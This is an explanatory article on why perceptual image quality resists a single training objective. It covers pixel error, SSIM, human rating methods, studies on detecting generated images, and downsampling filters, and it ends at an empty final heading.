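# Why perceptual image quality is hard to write as a single objective: downsampling, super-resolution and image synthesis

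## Training objectives, human ratings and the gap between them

Perceptual image quality is how good an image looks to people. The term covers how closely an image matches an original, how appealing it is on its own, and whether it can pass for a real photograph. Much of the software that shrinks, enlarges or creates pictures now consists of neural networks, which engineers train by having a computer lower or raise a single number over many small steps. A picture with a better number can still look worse to viewers.

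### What gradient training requires

A scalar objective is a single number, computed from a system's output, that training is meant to raise or lower. Engineers call it a loss when the aim is to lower it. The usual method is gradient descent. For each of the network's parameters (its adjustable numbers, often billions of them), the computer works out how much the loss would change if that parameter changed slightly. It then adjusts all the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. The loss therefore has to be quick to compute, because every step needs a new value, and differentiable, meaning the computer can calculate a slope for it.

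Human ratings are hard to use directly as a training objective. *The Fourth Challenge on Image Super-Resolution (×4) at NTIRE 2026* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition in enlarging images, in which one team, VEPG, trained its entry for 8,000 steps on batches of four image crops. Although this run was fairly short, having a panel of 15 people rate every output would have required 480,000 ratings. A rating of 3 out of 5 also doesn't show which pixels to change to raise it to a 4.

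Much simpler problems run into the same difficulty. Suppose a program sorts photographs into cats and dogs, and its makers want as few mistakes as possible. Grosse, in *Lecture 1, Part 3*, a set of university notes on machine learning, explains why gradient descent cannot reduce the count of mistakes directly: a tiny change to a parameter almost never flips a decision, so the count stays flat and its slope is zero. Engineers instead minimise a surrogate loss, which is easier to optimise and which they trust less than the quantity they care about. For classification the standard surrogate is cross-entropy. If $t$ is 1 for a cat and 0 for a dog, and $y$ is the probability of "cat" that the program gives, then

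$$L_{CE}(y,t) = -t\log y - (1-t)\log(1-y).$$

For a photograph of a cat, assigning "cat" a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6, and assigning it 0.00001 gives a loss of 11.5. Both lead to the same wrong decision, but the loss now has a slope that leads away from the worse one. With $K$ classes the formula becomes $-\sum_{k=1}^{K} t_k \log y_k$, where $t_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest, so only the probability of the correct class affects the loss. An image generator can use the same formula by treating the brightness of a pixel as one of 256 classes. Spreading the probability evenly over all 256 levels gives a loss of about 5.5 per pixel, while putting half of it on the correct level gives about 0.7.

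Reinforcement learning needs a score for every trial output, but it doesn't need the objective to have a slope. Grosse notes that it can therefore minimise the number of mistakes directly, though far less efficiently.

### Pixel error

For images the oldest and commonest loss is the mean squared error (MSE). Take an original $x$ and a copy $y$, each with $N$ pixels, subtract one from the other pixel by pixel, square the differences and average them:

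$$\mathrm{MSE}(x,y) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_i-y_i)^2.$$

Researchers often report the same quantity as a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels:

$$\mathrm{PSNR}(x,y) = 10\log_{10}\frac{L^2}{\mathrm{MSE}(x,y)},$$

where $L$ is the largest value a pixel can take. Higher is better, and each tenfold cut in MSE adds 10 dB. Wang and Bovik (2009), in *Mean Squared Error*, list the attractions. MSE has no settings to choose, costs one multiplication and two additions per pixel, and is differentiable and convex (bowl-shaped, with no false bottoms for an optimiser to get stuck in).

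For example, suppose an image consists of vertical stripes one pixel wide, alternating between 0.2 (dark) and 0.8 (light) on a scale from 0 to 1, and we change it in three ways.

| Change to the stripes | Difference at each pixel | MSE | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift sideways by one pixel | 0.6 | 0.36 | 4.4 dB |
| Replace with flat grey, 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 10.5 dB |
| Brighten by 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 20 dB |

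The shifted copy has the highest MSE of the three, four times that of a blank grey field. Yet its stripes have the same contrast and spacing as the original's, while the grey field has no stripes.

Ghildyal and Liu (2022), in *Shift-tolerant Perceptual Similarity Metric*, tested whether people notice shifts of one or two pixels. They showed 30 participants pairs of photographic patches side by side and asked whether the two were the same. Participants answered "same" for 80.7% of pairs with a one-pixel shift and 56.0% with a two-pixel shift, compared with 93.3% of identical pairs. The experimenters had warned participants to expect shifts, which probably made them more likely to notice than an ordinary viewer. The study used photographs rather than stripes, for which viewing distance also matters. From far enough away, the eye merges stripes into grey, so a plain grey field is a good copy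 of them. Image quality therefore depends on viewing conditions, which the MSE formula doesn't take into account.

Wang and Bovik altered a portrait photograph of Einstein in six ways, including a change of brightness, added noise, blur and heavy JPEG compression, so that every copy had nearly the same MSE. The values were between 306 and 313 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, a PSNR of about 23 dB. The brighter copy looks like the same photograph in better light, while the blurred and compressed ones look plainly damaged. Other copies, slightly shifted, rotated or shrunk, had higher MSE values of 577 to 873 but, in their judgement, almost no visible loss.

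They traced the failure to the formula's assumptions that an error's position, its sign and what the picture shows at that point do not matter. Adding 20 grey levels to every pixel gives an MSE of 400. Adding 20 to some pixels and subtracting 20 from others at random gives the same MSE but covers the whole picture in grain. The demonstration is well over a decade old, yet the 2026 competition that Chen and colleagues describe still ranked one of its two tracks on pixel error alone, measured by PSNR.

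MSE and PSNR are full-reference measures, which compare an output with the original, whereas no-reference measures use the output alone. *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (2017) disputes the intuition behind comparing with an original, that a copy close to a good picture should also be good, and therefore calls full-reference scores distortion measures rather than quality measures.

### How researchers turn judgement into data

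Checking whether a metric agrees with human judgement requires ratings from people, and the most established way to collect them is the mean opinion score (MOS). The ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, sets out the procedure in its standard *Methodologies for the subjective assessment of the quality of television images* (2023). At least 15 observers with normal eyesight and colour vision rate each image on its five-grade quality scale, from 5 (excellent) to 1 (bad), in sessions of no more than half an hour. The score is the average of their marks, which researchers must report with a 95% confidence interval of $\pm 1.96\,S/\sqrt{N}$, where $S$ is the standard deviation of the marks and $N$ the number of observers. With 15 observers and a standard deviation of 0.8, the interval is about ±0.4 of a grade. The ITU also warns against reading most such scores as absolute, because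 people mark an image differently depending on what else they have seen in the session.

People can also choose between two images instead of rating them on a scale. In a common version of this test, participants see a reference and two damaged versions, and choose the version closer to the reference. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018) notes that participants can decide for themselves which kind of similarity to attend to, so it adds a test with a correct answer. In that test, participants saw two patches for one second each, a quarter of a second apart, and said whether they were the same.

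When there is no original to compare with, researchers can run a real-or-fake test, in which an observer sees a generated picture and a photograph and picks the real one. The generated picture passes if observers do no better than chance. *RealGen* (2025) uses a similar test, in which a judge must choose the more realistic of two images from a pool that includes real photographs, with at least 3,000 comparisons for each model. The judge was GPT-5, a language model, so the win rates are evidence about human perception only to the extent that its judgments match people's.

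Public leaderboards collect pairwise choices on a much larger scale. A visitor types a prompt, sees two images from unnamed models and votes. As *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) describes the calculation, each model $i$ receives a strength $r_i$, and the operators fit the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable under the Bradley-Terry formula

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}}.$$

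They then publish the strengths on the Elo scale, on which a lead of 400 points means an expected win rate of 90.9%, as *T2AV-Compass* (2025), a benchmark for generated video with sound, explains. On 29 November 2026, Arena's text-to-image board (2026) held 953,510 votes on 88 models. For art prompts, it listed OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst at 1,422, four points ahead of the runner-up, which means an expected win rate of only 50.6%. Scores from different boards aren't comparable, because the voters and opponents differ. Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* gives the top setting of the same model 1,195. Engineers can also fit the Bradley-Terry formula to single images, using a neural network to predict each image's strength. The network is then a reward model, of the kind described in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026), and its score can serve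 as a training objective.

One more tool compares a formula with the people. Rank correlation (SRCC) looks only at order. If $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of image $i$ among $n$ images, and there are no ties, then

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

Suppose a viewer ranks the shifted stripes first, the brightened stripes second and the grey field last. MSE ranks the brightened stripes first, the grey field second and the shifted stripes last. The squared rank differences add up to 6 and $\rho$ is −0.5, which is worse than no relation (0). Three images are far too few for a serious test. Even with thousands, SRCC measures agreement only on the images in the test set, and training can produce images unlike any of them.

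### Three tasks

How much a formula can do depends on what information the system has. In downsampling, which means making a smaller image from a larger one, the system has the full original and must choose the small image that best represents it. Pixel error is a poor guide to that choice, and one alternative compares local structure instead of single pixels.

Super-resolution reverses downsampling, but part of the information is gone. Enlarging an image four times in each direction requires sixteen output pixels for every input pixel. Many different originals would have shrunk to the same input, and a network that minimises squared error outputs a blurred average of them. During training, at least, the original is available for comparison.

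Image synthesis starts from a text prompt or from no input at all. There is no original image to compare the output with, so full-reference measures cannot be used, and many quite different images may all be good answers to the same prompt.

### The argument

The case against a single objective for perceptual quality rests on four claims.

1. People can judge images more reliably than they can define what they are judging.
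2. Training needs a number that a computer can calculate.
3. Every number known so far departs from people's judgement somewhere.
4. Optimisation finds those departures.

If all four hold, a system trained hard enough on any known scalar objective will produce images that look worse than their scores suggest. This does not rule out a better objective that nobody has found yet. Wang and Bovik had little doubt that an exact simulation of the human visual system would predict perceived fidelity accurately, but they objected that nobody knew enough to build one.

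Human raters are not very consistent. In Ghildyal and Liu's study, they called identical patches different 6.7% of the time, and the ITU reports systematic differences between laboratories. Their votes also reflect things the studies weren't meant to measure. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) describes 10,000 simulated Elo rankings built from participants' choices, in which ratings rose with the attractiveness of the faces shown. The argument still holds as long as people do better by looking at images than by writing down a rule, as almost anyone would with the stripes.

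Training needs a number that can be computed, but that number often reflects the goal only loosely. SamsungAICamera, the team that won both tracks of the 2026 competition, wanted to train on NIQE, a no-reference quality score that is itself a surrogate for human opinion. The available NIQE code was unstable when the team tried to compute gradients, so they used a differentiable approximation of the score instead.

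There is good evidence that current measures of image quality depart from human judgement, including those that neural networks learn from human ratings. In *Invariance of deep image quality metrics to affine transformations*, Alabau-Bosque, Daudén-Oliver and colleagues (2024) measured how far an image can shift, rotate, change size or change in the colour of its lighting before people notice, and calculated the corresponding thresholds for six measures, four of them deep networks. None matched people on all the transformations. The conversion between the human and computed scales relied on only five observers, so the exact thresholds are less certain than the overall mismatch. Individual faults can still be fixed. Ghildyal and Liu counted how often a one-pixel shift reversed a measure's ranking of two damaged images, and reduced the rate from 2.6% to 0.7% for one popular learned measure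 by redesigning its network. Defenders of objectives can fairly argue that such repairs could continue until the remaining departures are too small to matter.

How much the remaining gap between quality measures and human ratings matters depends on how thoroughly a model is optimised for those measures. The perceptual track of the 2026 competition ranked entries by a sum of six quality measures, with no human votes. SamsungAICamera included all six in its training loss and came first, which shows that the measures can be optimised but not what viewers would have thought of the images. HONORAICamera, which came third, added a loss aimed at one of the six. The team found that this improved the no-reference scores but could also introduce false textures and fine-grained artefacts, and that textures looked more natural without it. The judgement about how the images looked was the team's own impression,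 not the result of a rating study.

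## What people judge: fidelity, appearance and photorealism

Researchers ask raters to judge at least three things: fidelity (how closely an image matches an original), appearance (how good it looks) and realism (whether it could be a photograph). An image can do well on one and badly on another. Yet the claim that people judge images more reliably than they can define what they are judging assumes that they all judge the same thing.

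A portrait can look more appealing but less real. Attractive faces raised ratings in the simulated Elo rankings. But in *AI Hyperrealism*, Miller, Steward and colleagues (2023) asked people whether portraits showed real humans or came from a computer, and attractive faces got fewer "human" votes, other attributes being equal. Smooth skin had an even stronger negative effect. A filter that smooths skin would therefore probably gain votes for appearance and lose votes for realism. In training, preference votes can push a generator towards glossy pictures, while real-or-fake votes push it the other way.

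### When people prefer the copy

If people cared only about fidelity, they would never prefer an altered copy to the original. Chen, Wu and colleagues tested this in *Toward Generalized Image Quality Assessment* (2025) with 29,868 crops from photographs. They made six versions of each crop, at varying quality, using an enhancer built on a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise step by step. For the resulting dataset, DiffIQA, 240 people compared the versions with their sources, side by side and in random order. Of their 537,624 votes, 40.9% rated the enhanced version better than the source, 43.2% rated it worse and 15.9% rated the two similar.

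Pixel error cannot reproduce votes that prefer an enhanced image to its source, because an exact copy of the source always gets the best possible score. PSNR matched raters' rankings on only 18.2% of pairs where they found the enhanced images better than the source, compared with 92.1% where they found them worse.

The same team built a second test, SRIQA-Bench, from 100 photographs. They degraded each one, restored it with ten super-resolution methods, and had 40 people compare all 55 pairs among the ten results and the original, with at least ten votes on each pair. PSNR's ranking matched people's judgement on 34.7% of pairs, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing. Eight of the ten methods generate plausible texture, which rarely lines up with the original pixel by pixel. The other two produce plainer images with less invented detail, which tend to have lower pixel error even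 though people generally don't prefer them.

Chen and colleagues told SRIQA-Bench raters to compare fidelity first, and to choose the better-looking image only if the two were about equally faithful. Unless the raters ignored this, much of their disagreement with PSNR must come from people judging fidelity differently from how PSNR measures it, so the disagreement doesn't prove that people prefer good looks to fidelity. The DiffIQA raters were told to look mainly at naturalness and visible distortion, but to mark an image down if invented details had changed its content. In one case the enhanced picture was sharper than its source but had garbled lettering, and they rated it worse.

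A-FINE, the measure that Chen and colleagues designed for such cases, combines two of the three questions in one number. For an original $x$ and a test image $y$,

$$D(x,y) = F(x,y) + \lambda(x,y)\,N(y), \qquad \lambda(x,y) = e^{k\,(N(x)-N(y))}.$$

$F$ measures the loss of fidelity and $N$ measures the lack of naturalness. A neural network computes both, and a lower $D$ means a better image. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much naturalness counts. If $k$ were 1, $\lambda$ would be 2.7 for a test image one unit more natural than the original, and 0.37 for one that is one unit less natural. When the original is much more natural than the test image, $\lambda$ approaches zero and A-FINE becomes an ordinary fidelity measure.

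On SRIQA-Bench, A-FINE agreed with people on 82.4% of pairs. This is good evidence that a single objective can work, because one number covered both fidelity and naturalness. However, A-FINE learned how to balance the two from people's votes, which depended on the instructions they were given. Asking them only "which looks better?" would probably have produced a different balance. Chen and colleagues also found a trade-off between accuracy on enhanced images and accuracy on damaged ones, and they warn that a poor original can bias the fidelity term.

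### What counts as photorealistic

Ferwerda (2003), in *Three Varieties of Realism in Computer Graphics*, distinguished three kinds of realism. An image has physical realism if it sends the same light to the eye as the scene would. It has photorealism if it produces the same visual response as the scene, even if the light differs. It has functional realism if it gives viewers the same information about the scene, such as the shapes and positions of objects, so that they can use it for a task. A line drawing in an assembly manual can be functionally realistic although it doesn't look like a photograph.

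No existing display can achieve full physical realism. Zhong explains in *Path from Photorealism to Perceptual Realism* that it would take impractical amounts of storage and computing power, and finer control of light than displays have. Matching the visual response is easier because the eye misses small errors. Zhong built a stereoscopic display that showed virtual objects next to real ones, and in more than half of the trials participants could not find any difference.

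Later authors interpret Ferwerda's photorealism in two ways. *Investigating the Effect of Prior Exposure and Fidelity on Quality and Realism* (2025) defines it as producing the same response as the scene, and *The Effect of Photorealism Consistency between the Virtual Hands and Environment* (2026) as being indistinguishable from a photograph. These definitions differ because photographs don't always look like the scenes they show, as the three cases below illustrate. The answers given for each case are expected, not measured.

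| Image | Same response as the scene? | Taken for a photograph? | Looks good? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavily retouched portrait | No, the skin has lost its texture | Often doubted | Usually |
| Blurry phone snapshot | No, fine detail is missing | Usually | Rarely |
| Flawless rendering of a room | Nearly, on a good display | Often doubted | Usually |

A retouched portrait may not look like a photograph, even though it was taken with a camera. Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, name retouching as one reason people confuse real portraits with generated ones. In their experiment, participants recognised some genuine photographs as real only 28% of the time. Generated images with an amateur look fooled people more easily than ones with a studio look, according to ITC.ua's report on a Microsoft study.

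The room in the flawless rendering may never have existed, so nobody can look at it to check whether the image produces "the same response as the scene". The same is true of most scenes that image generators produce. For image synthesis, a more usable definition of photorealism is that people cannot tell the image from a photograph. Resembling a photograph is too weak a test. The teaching page *Photo-Realism* points out that photorealist painters exaggerate photographic traits such as shallow depth of field, and that viewers rarely mistake the paintings for photographs.

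Kamali and colleagues define photorealism by how often people misclassify an image, with more errors meaning greater photorealism. They preferred this to asking "Is the image photorealistic?", which leaves each participant to decide what the word means.

### Telling generated images from photographs

Miller and colleagues showed each of 124 White American adults 50 real faces and 50 generated by StyleGAN2, which is now an old generator. All the faces were White, and the generated ones had been screened for obvious faults. Participants judged 65.9% of the generated faces to be human, but only 51.1% of the real ones, an effect Miller and colleagues call hyperrealism. They also reanalysed an earlier experiment with 315 participants and found the same effect for White faces (69.5% of generated faces against 52.2% of real ones) but not for other faces (50.5% against 51.3%). This may be because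 about 69% of the faces StyleGAN2 had learned from were White.

It is uncertain whether hyperrealism extends to newer generators. *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* reports that participants judged real faces to be real more often than diffusion-generated faces of several ethnic groups. By contrast, *When fakes feel real* again found that people, especially older adults, saw fakes as more real than genuine images.

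Larger and more recent experiments have measured how often people answer correctly. Besides Kamali and colleagues' study, they include *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, 2025), which analysed about 287,000 answers from an online game run by Microsoft. The image counts below for that study come from PC Gamer. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025) deliberately used difficult cases. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026) tested portraits from two leading generators of July 2025.

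| Study | Participants | Images | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kamali and colleagues, main phase | 37,568 | 450 generated, 149 real | 76% on generated, 74% on real |
| Roca and colleagues | over 12,500 | 700 generated, 350 real | 62% |
| Pavão | 165 | 120, generated and real | 54% |
| Kim and Kim | 1,664 | 140 generated, 70 real | 85% |

The newest images in the table were the easiest to identify, so the percentages can't measure the generators alone. They also depend heavily on how the images were selected. Kamali and colleagues picked their 450 images from more than 3,000. When they later generated new images from 39 of the same prompts and used them without picking, the hand-picked images were harder to identify than 84% of the new ones. Viewing time also affected accuracy on generated images, which rose from 72% after one second to 82% after twenty.

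The proportion of real images also affects what counts as a good score. Two thirds of the images in both Kim and Kim's pool and the Microsoft collection were generated. If participants saw them in those proportions, someone who answered "AI" every time would have scored 67%, better than the Microsoft players did. Even Kim and Kim's generators now have successors, so none of these figures apply to the best models at the end of 2026.

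### "Judged real" is a different target from "indistinguishable"

Miller and colleagues' result shows why a high share of "real" votes is not the same as success at imitation. Let $H$ be the share of real faces that people judge real, and $G$ the share of generated faces that they judge real. Psychologists measure how well people separate the two with

$$d' = z(H) - z(G),$$

where $z$ converts a share into a position on the normal curve (50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1). If people can't tell the images apart, $H$ equals $G$ and $d'$ is zero. The average shares in the 2023 experiment give $0.03 - 0.41 = -0.38$. Calculated for each participant and then averaged, the value was −0.49. Participants could therefore tell the two kinds of face apart to some extent, but they attached the labels the wrong way round.

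A second experiment confirmed that the difference was visible. Another 610 people, who did not know that any of the faces were generated, rated them on 14 attributes such as symmetry, memorability and smoothness of skin. A simple machine-learning classifier using only these ratings separated generated from real faces with 94% accuracy.

An engineer can train a generator to make $G$ as high as possible or to make it equal to $H$. Once $G$ exceeds $H$, raising it further makes the imitation worse. Maximizing $G$ also rewards repetition. In the experiment, 93% of participants voted "human" for the most convincing generated face, so a generator that produced only that portrait would score 93%. Anyone who saw two of its pictures would notice they were the same, so how well a generator can pass depends partly on how much the observer remembers.

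The share of "real" votes can also change when the images stay the same. *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025) asked participants which answer they leaned towards when they could not decide. The answer was "AI-generated" for 70% of those who had seen everyday scenes and 89% of those who had seen more sensitive subjects. If the public grows more suspicious, $G$ will fall for every generator, and $H$ will fall too. Unlike a count of "real" votes, $d'$ corrects for this kind of bias.

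### What an average leaves out

Most of these results are averages over many people, which can hide disagreement. If half the raters give an image 1 out of 5 and half give it 5, its mean opinion score is 3, the same as for an image that everyone rates 3. With 1,000 raters, the confidence interval would be only about ±0.12, even though nobody gave the image a 3. Individual ability also varies. In *Where's the liability in the Generative Era?* (2025), participants trying to pick out images generated by DALL-E 3 were right 72% of the time on average, but individual scores ranged from 59% to 89%.

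Some of the disagreement comes from how people are asked to rate realism. In *A Gaze-Based Study for Investigating the Perception of Visual Realism*, Elhelw, Nicolaou and colleagues (2008) warn that ratings depend on each observer's own idea of realism, how they interpret the ends of the scale, and the instructions they are given.

Viewing conditions account for more of it. Miller and colleagues excluded phone users and asked participants to adjust their screens so that each face spanned 12 degrees of their field of view at about 50 cm, or roughly 10.5 cm across. Kim and Kim let people choose their own device, and accuracy was 3.65 percentage points higher on computers than on phones. It also fell by 0.61 points per year of age on phones, compared with 0.23 on computers. Because people chose their device, part of the gap may reflect differences between phone and computer users. Still, a generator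 whose images pass as real on a phone may not pass on a large monitor, and averaging accuracy across devices hides this.

Pairwise choices can also be intransitive, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. Even a perfectly careful rater could make such choices by following the SRIQA-Bench instructions. Suppose three images have the following scores, and the rater treats a one-point difference in fidelity as "about equal".

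| Image | Fidelity | Looks |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 3 |

A and B are about equally faithful, so the rater picks B, which looks better. The rater picks C over B for the same reason. But A is clearly more faithful than C, so the rater picks A over C. No single score per image can reproduce these choices, because B would need a higher score than A, C higher than B, and A higher than C. The Bradley-Terry formula would give all three images the same strength and predict even odds for every pair. Chen and colleagues don't report how often such cycles occurred.

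One argument for a single objective is that raters agree well enough in practice, and the DiffIQA votes support it. Three people judged each of the 179,208 pairs as better, similar or worse, and all three gave different answers on only 1.05% of pairs. Random votes with the same overall share of each answer would have split this way on about 17% of pairs. The test is lenient, since it counts two votes for "better" and one for "worse" as agreement. But A-FINE's 82.4% accuracy on SRIQA-Bench also suggests that the preferences there are mostly consistent, because no formula could predict random preferences that well. People's judgement is therefore consistent enough to serve as a target once someone has decided which question to ask. The DiffIQA raters were taught which question to answer in about two hours of training with example images before voting.

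## Downsampling: choosing the small image that best stands for a large one

A program that shrinks a photograph has no correct small image to compare its result with, even though it has the whole original to work from. Reducing the width and height to a quarter replaces every 16 pixels with one, which the program can calculate from any part of the picture. Liang, Garg and colleagues (2024) point out in *Deep Generative Model based Rate-Distortion for Image Downscaling Assessment* that a low-resolution photograph of the same scene can't serve as the correct image, because it depends on the particular camera. Engineers therefore have to decide what the small image should preserve before they can write an objective, just as the DiffIQA raters had to learn which question to answer before they voted.

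### Aliasing and the standard filters

The simplest method is subsampling, which keeps every fourth pixel in each row and column and discards the rest. It distorts fine patterns. Suppose the original contains vertical stripes that repeat every 5 pixels. Counting from 0, the program keeps pixels 0, 4, 8, 12 and 16, which lie at positions 0, 4, 3, 2 and 1 within the pattern. The next pixel it keeps, pixel 20, is at position 0 again. The small image therefore shows stripes that repeat every 5 of its own pixels, or every 20 pixels of the original, four times as far apart as the real ones. Engineers call this aliasing. In photographs it can turn woven cloth and distant brickwork into coarse ripples, and slanted edges into staircases.

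The usual remedy comes from the sampling theorem in signal processing. A row of pixels can represent a repeating pattern only if each repeat takes up more than two pixels, which after a fourfold reduction means more than eight pixels of the original. The standard procedure therefore filters out finer patterns before subsampling, because they would otherwise appear as false patterns in the small image. A filter replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it, and the pattern of weights is its kernel.

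The box filter, which gives equal weight to every pixel in a block, is only a rough solution. In the stripe example, the average of any four neighbouring pixels leaves out one of the five positions in the pattern, so the false stripes remain at a quarter of their contrast. The bicubic filter, a common default in image software, covers a wider area with weights that fall off smoothly with distance.

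The Lanczos filter comes closer to the theoretical ideal, which would remove everything finer than the limit and leave everything coarser untouched. It keeps more detail than the other two, but some of its weights are clearly negative, and negative weights exaggerate edges. For example, if the weights are −0.1, 1.2 and −0.1 and an edge separates pixels of 0.2 from pixels of 0.8, the last dark pixel becomes 0.14 and the first light one becomes 0.86. The result is ringing, a darker line and a lighter line along the edge.

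Filtered images tend to look soft. Grass, hair and skin pores are mostly finer than the limit, so the filter replaces them with their average colour. Ordinary filters also weaken detail slightly coarser than the limit, which the small image could have shown. Kopf, Shamir and Peers, in *Content-Adaptive Image Downscaling* (2013), trace the problem to using the same kernel everywhere, which forces a single compromise between blur and aliasing on the whole image.

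The soft version has some merit. Shrinking a picture on a screen is a little like stepping back from it, so a filter that averages fine detail is a fair model of what a distant viewer would see. But someone looking at a thumbnail may want a sense of how the picture looks up close, where the grass has texture.

### Kernels that follow the picture

Kopf and colleagues gave every pixel of the small image its own kernel, which can stretch along an edge instead of averaging across it. An input pixel counts for more if it is close to the kernel in both position and colour. For output pixel $k$, the weight of input pixel $i$ is proportional to

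$$\exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}(p_i-\mu_k)^{\top}\Sigma_k^{-1}(p_i-\mu_k)\right)\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert c_i-\nu_k\rVert^2}{2\sigma_k^2}\right).$$

Here $p_i$ and $c_i$ are the input pixel's position and colour, $\mu_k$ and $\Sigma_k$ are the centre and shape of the kernel, and $\nu_k$ is its colour, which becomes the colour of the output pixel. $\sigma_k$ sets how much $c_i$ can differ from $\nu_k$ and still count.

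The objective is to reconstruct the original image by finding the kernels that make it most probable. The program alternates between dividing each input pixel among the kernels that fit it best and resetting each kernel's centre, shape and colour to the weighted average of its share of the pixels.

With this objective alone, kernels drifted away from the pixel grid, which scrambled the small image. In one example, a single output pixel covered a long stretch of a thin dark line while its neighbour covered only the light background, so the line broke up. Kopf and colleagues therefore added a correction after every round. It keeps each kernel's centre within a quarter of an output pixel of its place on the grid, limits the kernels' size, and softens them where an edge in the small image would run in a different direction from the edge in the original. Kopf and colleagues also set $\sigma_k$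 by hand, because the value that gave the best reconstruction often made the image too smooth.

The reconstruction score thus captured only part of what they wanted, and they added rules for the rest. This supports the claim that optimisation finds cases where a score and human judgement disagree, but it also shows that people can sometimes write a constraint against a fault they can see.

### Structural similarity

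Instead of adding rules to an error score, one can replace the error score. Wang, Bovik and two colleagues introduced the best-known replacement, structural similarity (SSIM), in 2004. It compares small patches of two images by their brightness, contrast and structure. For a patch $h$ of the original and the matching patch $x$ of the copy, let $\mu_h$ and $\mu_x$ be the mean pixel values, $\sigma_h$ and $\sigma_x$ the standard deviations, which serve as the measure of contrast, and $\sigma_{xh}$ the covariance, which is positive if the two patches tend to be light and dark in the same places. Then

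$$\mathrm{SSIM}(h,x)=\underbrace{\frac{2\mu_h\mu_x}{\mu_h^2+\mu_x^2}}_{\text{brightness}}\cdot\underbrace{\frac{2\sigma_h\sigma_x}{\sigma_h^2+\sigma_x^2}}_{\text{contrast}}\cdot\underbrace{\frac{\sigma_{xh}}{\sigma_h\sigma_x}}_{\text{structure}}.$$

The brightness term is 1 if the means are equal and falls as the difference between them grows, and the contrast term does the same for the standard deviations. The structure term is the ordinary correlation between the patches, from 1 (the same pattern) through 0 (unrelated) to −1 (the inverted pattern). Practical versions add small constants so that a flat patch doesn't cause a division by zero. The score for a whole image is the average over its patches.

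SSIM penalizes a change in brightness far less than pixel error does. For the striped image with values of 0.2 and 0.8, brightening by 0.1 gives an SSIM of 0.98. Flat grey scores about 0. Shifting the stripes by one pixel swaps light and dark and gives about −1, the worst possible score. SSIM therefore ranks the three copies in the same order as MSE, with the shifted stripes last. This sensitivity to shifts matters less in downsampling, where the small image stays aligned with the original.

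### The small image with the highest SSIM

Öztireli and Gross, in *Perceptually Based Downscaling of Images* (2015), worked out which small image has the highest SSIM with its original. SSIM compares images of equal size, so they enlarge the small image by repeating each pixel over the block of the original it replaces. They then take a 2 × 2 patch of the small image and look for the four pixel values, $d_1$ to $d_4$, that give the highest SSIM. Let $l_i$ be the average of the original over block $i$, and $\sigma_l$ the standard deviation of the four block averages.

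Suppose for the moment that the mean $\mu_x$ and contrast $\sigma_x$ of the new patch are fixed. The brightness and contrast terms are then fixed too, and only the covariance can change. Because the enlarged patch has a single value in each block, the covariance depends on the original only through the block averages:

$$\sigma_{xh}=\frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{4}(d_i-\mu_x)(l_i-\mu_h).$$

For a given contrast, this sum is largest when each $d_i-\mu_x$ is the same positive multiple of $l_i-\mu_h$, and the covariance then equals $\sigma_x\sigma_l$. Putting that into the formula for SSIM gives

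$$\mathrm{SSIM}=\frac{2\mu_h\mu_x}{\mu_h^2+\mu_x^2}\cdot\frac{2\sigma_h\sigma_x}{\sigma_h^2+\sigma_x^2}\cdot\frac{\sigma_l}{\sigma_h}.$$

The factor $\sigma_l/\sigma_h$ depends only on the original. The other two reach their maximum of 1 when $\mu_x=\mu_h$ and $\sigma_x=\sigma_h$. The best values are therefore

$$d_i^{*}=\mu_h+\frac{\sigma_h}{\sigma_l}\,(l_i-\mu_h).$$

The filter takes the difference between each block average in the box-filtered image and the local mean, multiplies it by the contrast of the original divided by the contrast of the block averages, and adds the result to the local mean. This gives the small patch as much contrast as the original patch. The filter works like the sharpening tool in a photo editor, except that the original image determines how much to sharpen at each point.

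Each small pixel belongs to four overlapping patches, so the program averages the four answers. The average isn't exactly the best image for all the patches together, but when Öztireli and Gross searched for that image directly on some of their pictures, SSIM never differed by more than 0.02. Faults in the output therefore come almost entirely from the objective rather than from incomplete optimisation.

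For example, a patch might have four blocks with averages of 0.4, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6, where half the pixels in each block lie 0.2 above its average and half lie 0.2 below. The local mean is 0.5. The block averages have a variance of 0.005, and the variation within the blocks adds $0.2^2=0.04$, so the original has a variance of 0.045. That is nine times the variance of the block averages, so the ratio of the contrasts, measured by standard deviation, is 3.

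| Method | Small image | SSIM | MSE after enlarging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box filter | 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| SSIM-optimal filter | 0.2, 0.5, 0.5, 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.06 |

The two scores rank the small images differently. The box filter always gives the lowest MSE here, because a block's average is the single value with the lowest squared error. Subsampling would give an MSE of 0.08, whichever pixels it kept.

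Whether the SSIM-optimal version is the better picture depends on what the fine variation was. If it was gravel, this version keeps some of the roughness by turning variation too fine to show into differences between neighbouring pixels. If it was sensor noise, the filter has tripled the contrast between blocks with no benefit. The formula uses only averages and contrasts, which are the same in both cases, so it gives the same result for both, whereas a person who recognised the gravel or the noise would choose a different version for each.

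### What viewers preferred

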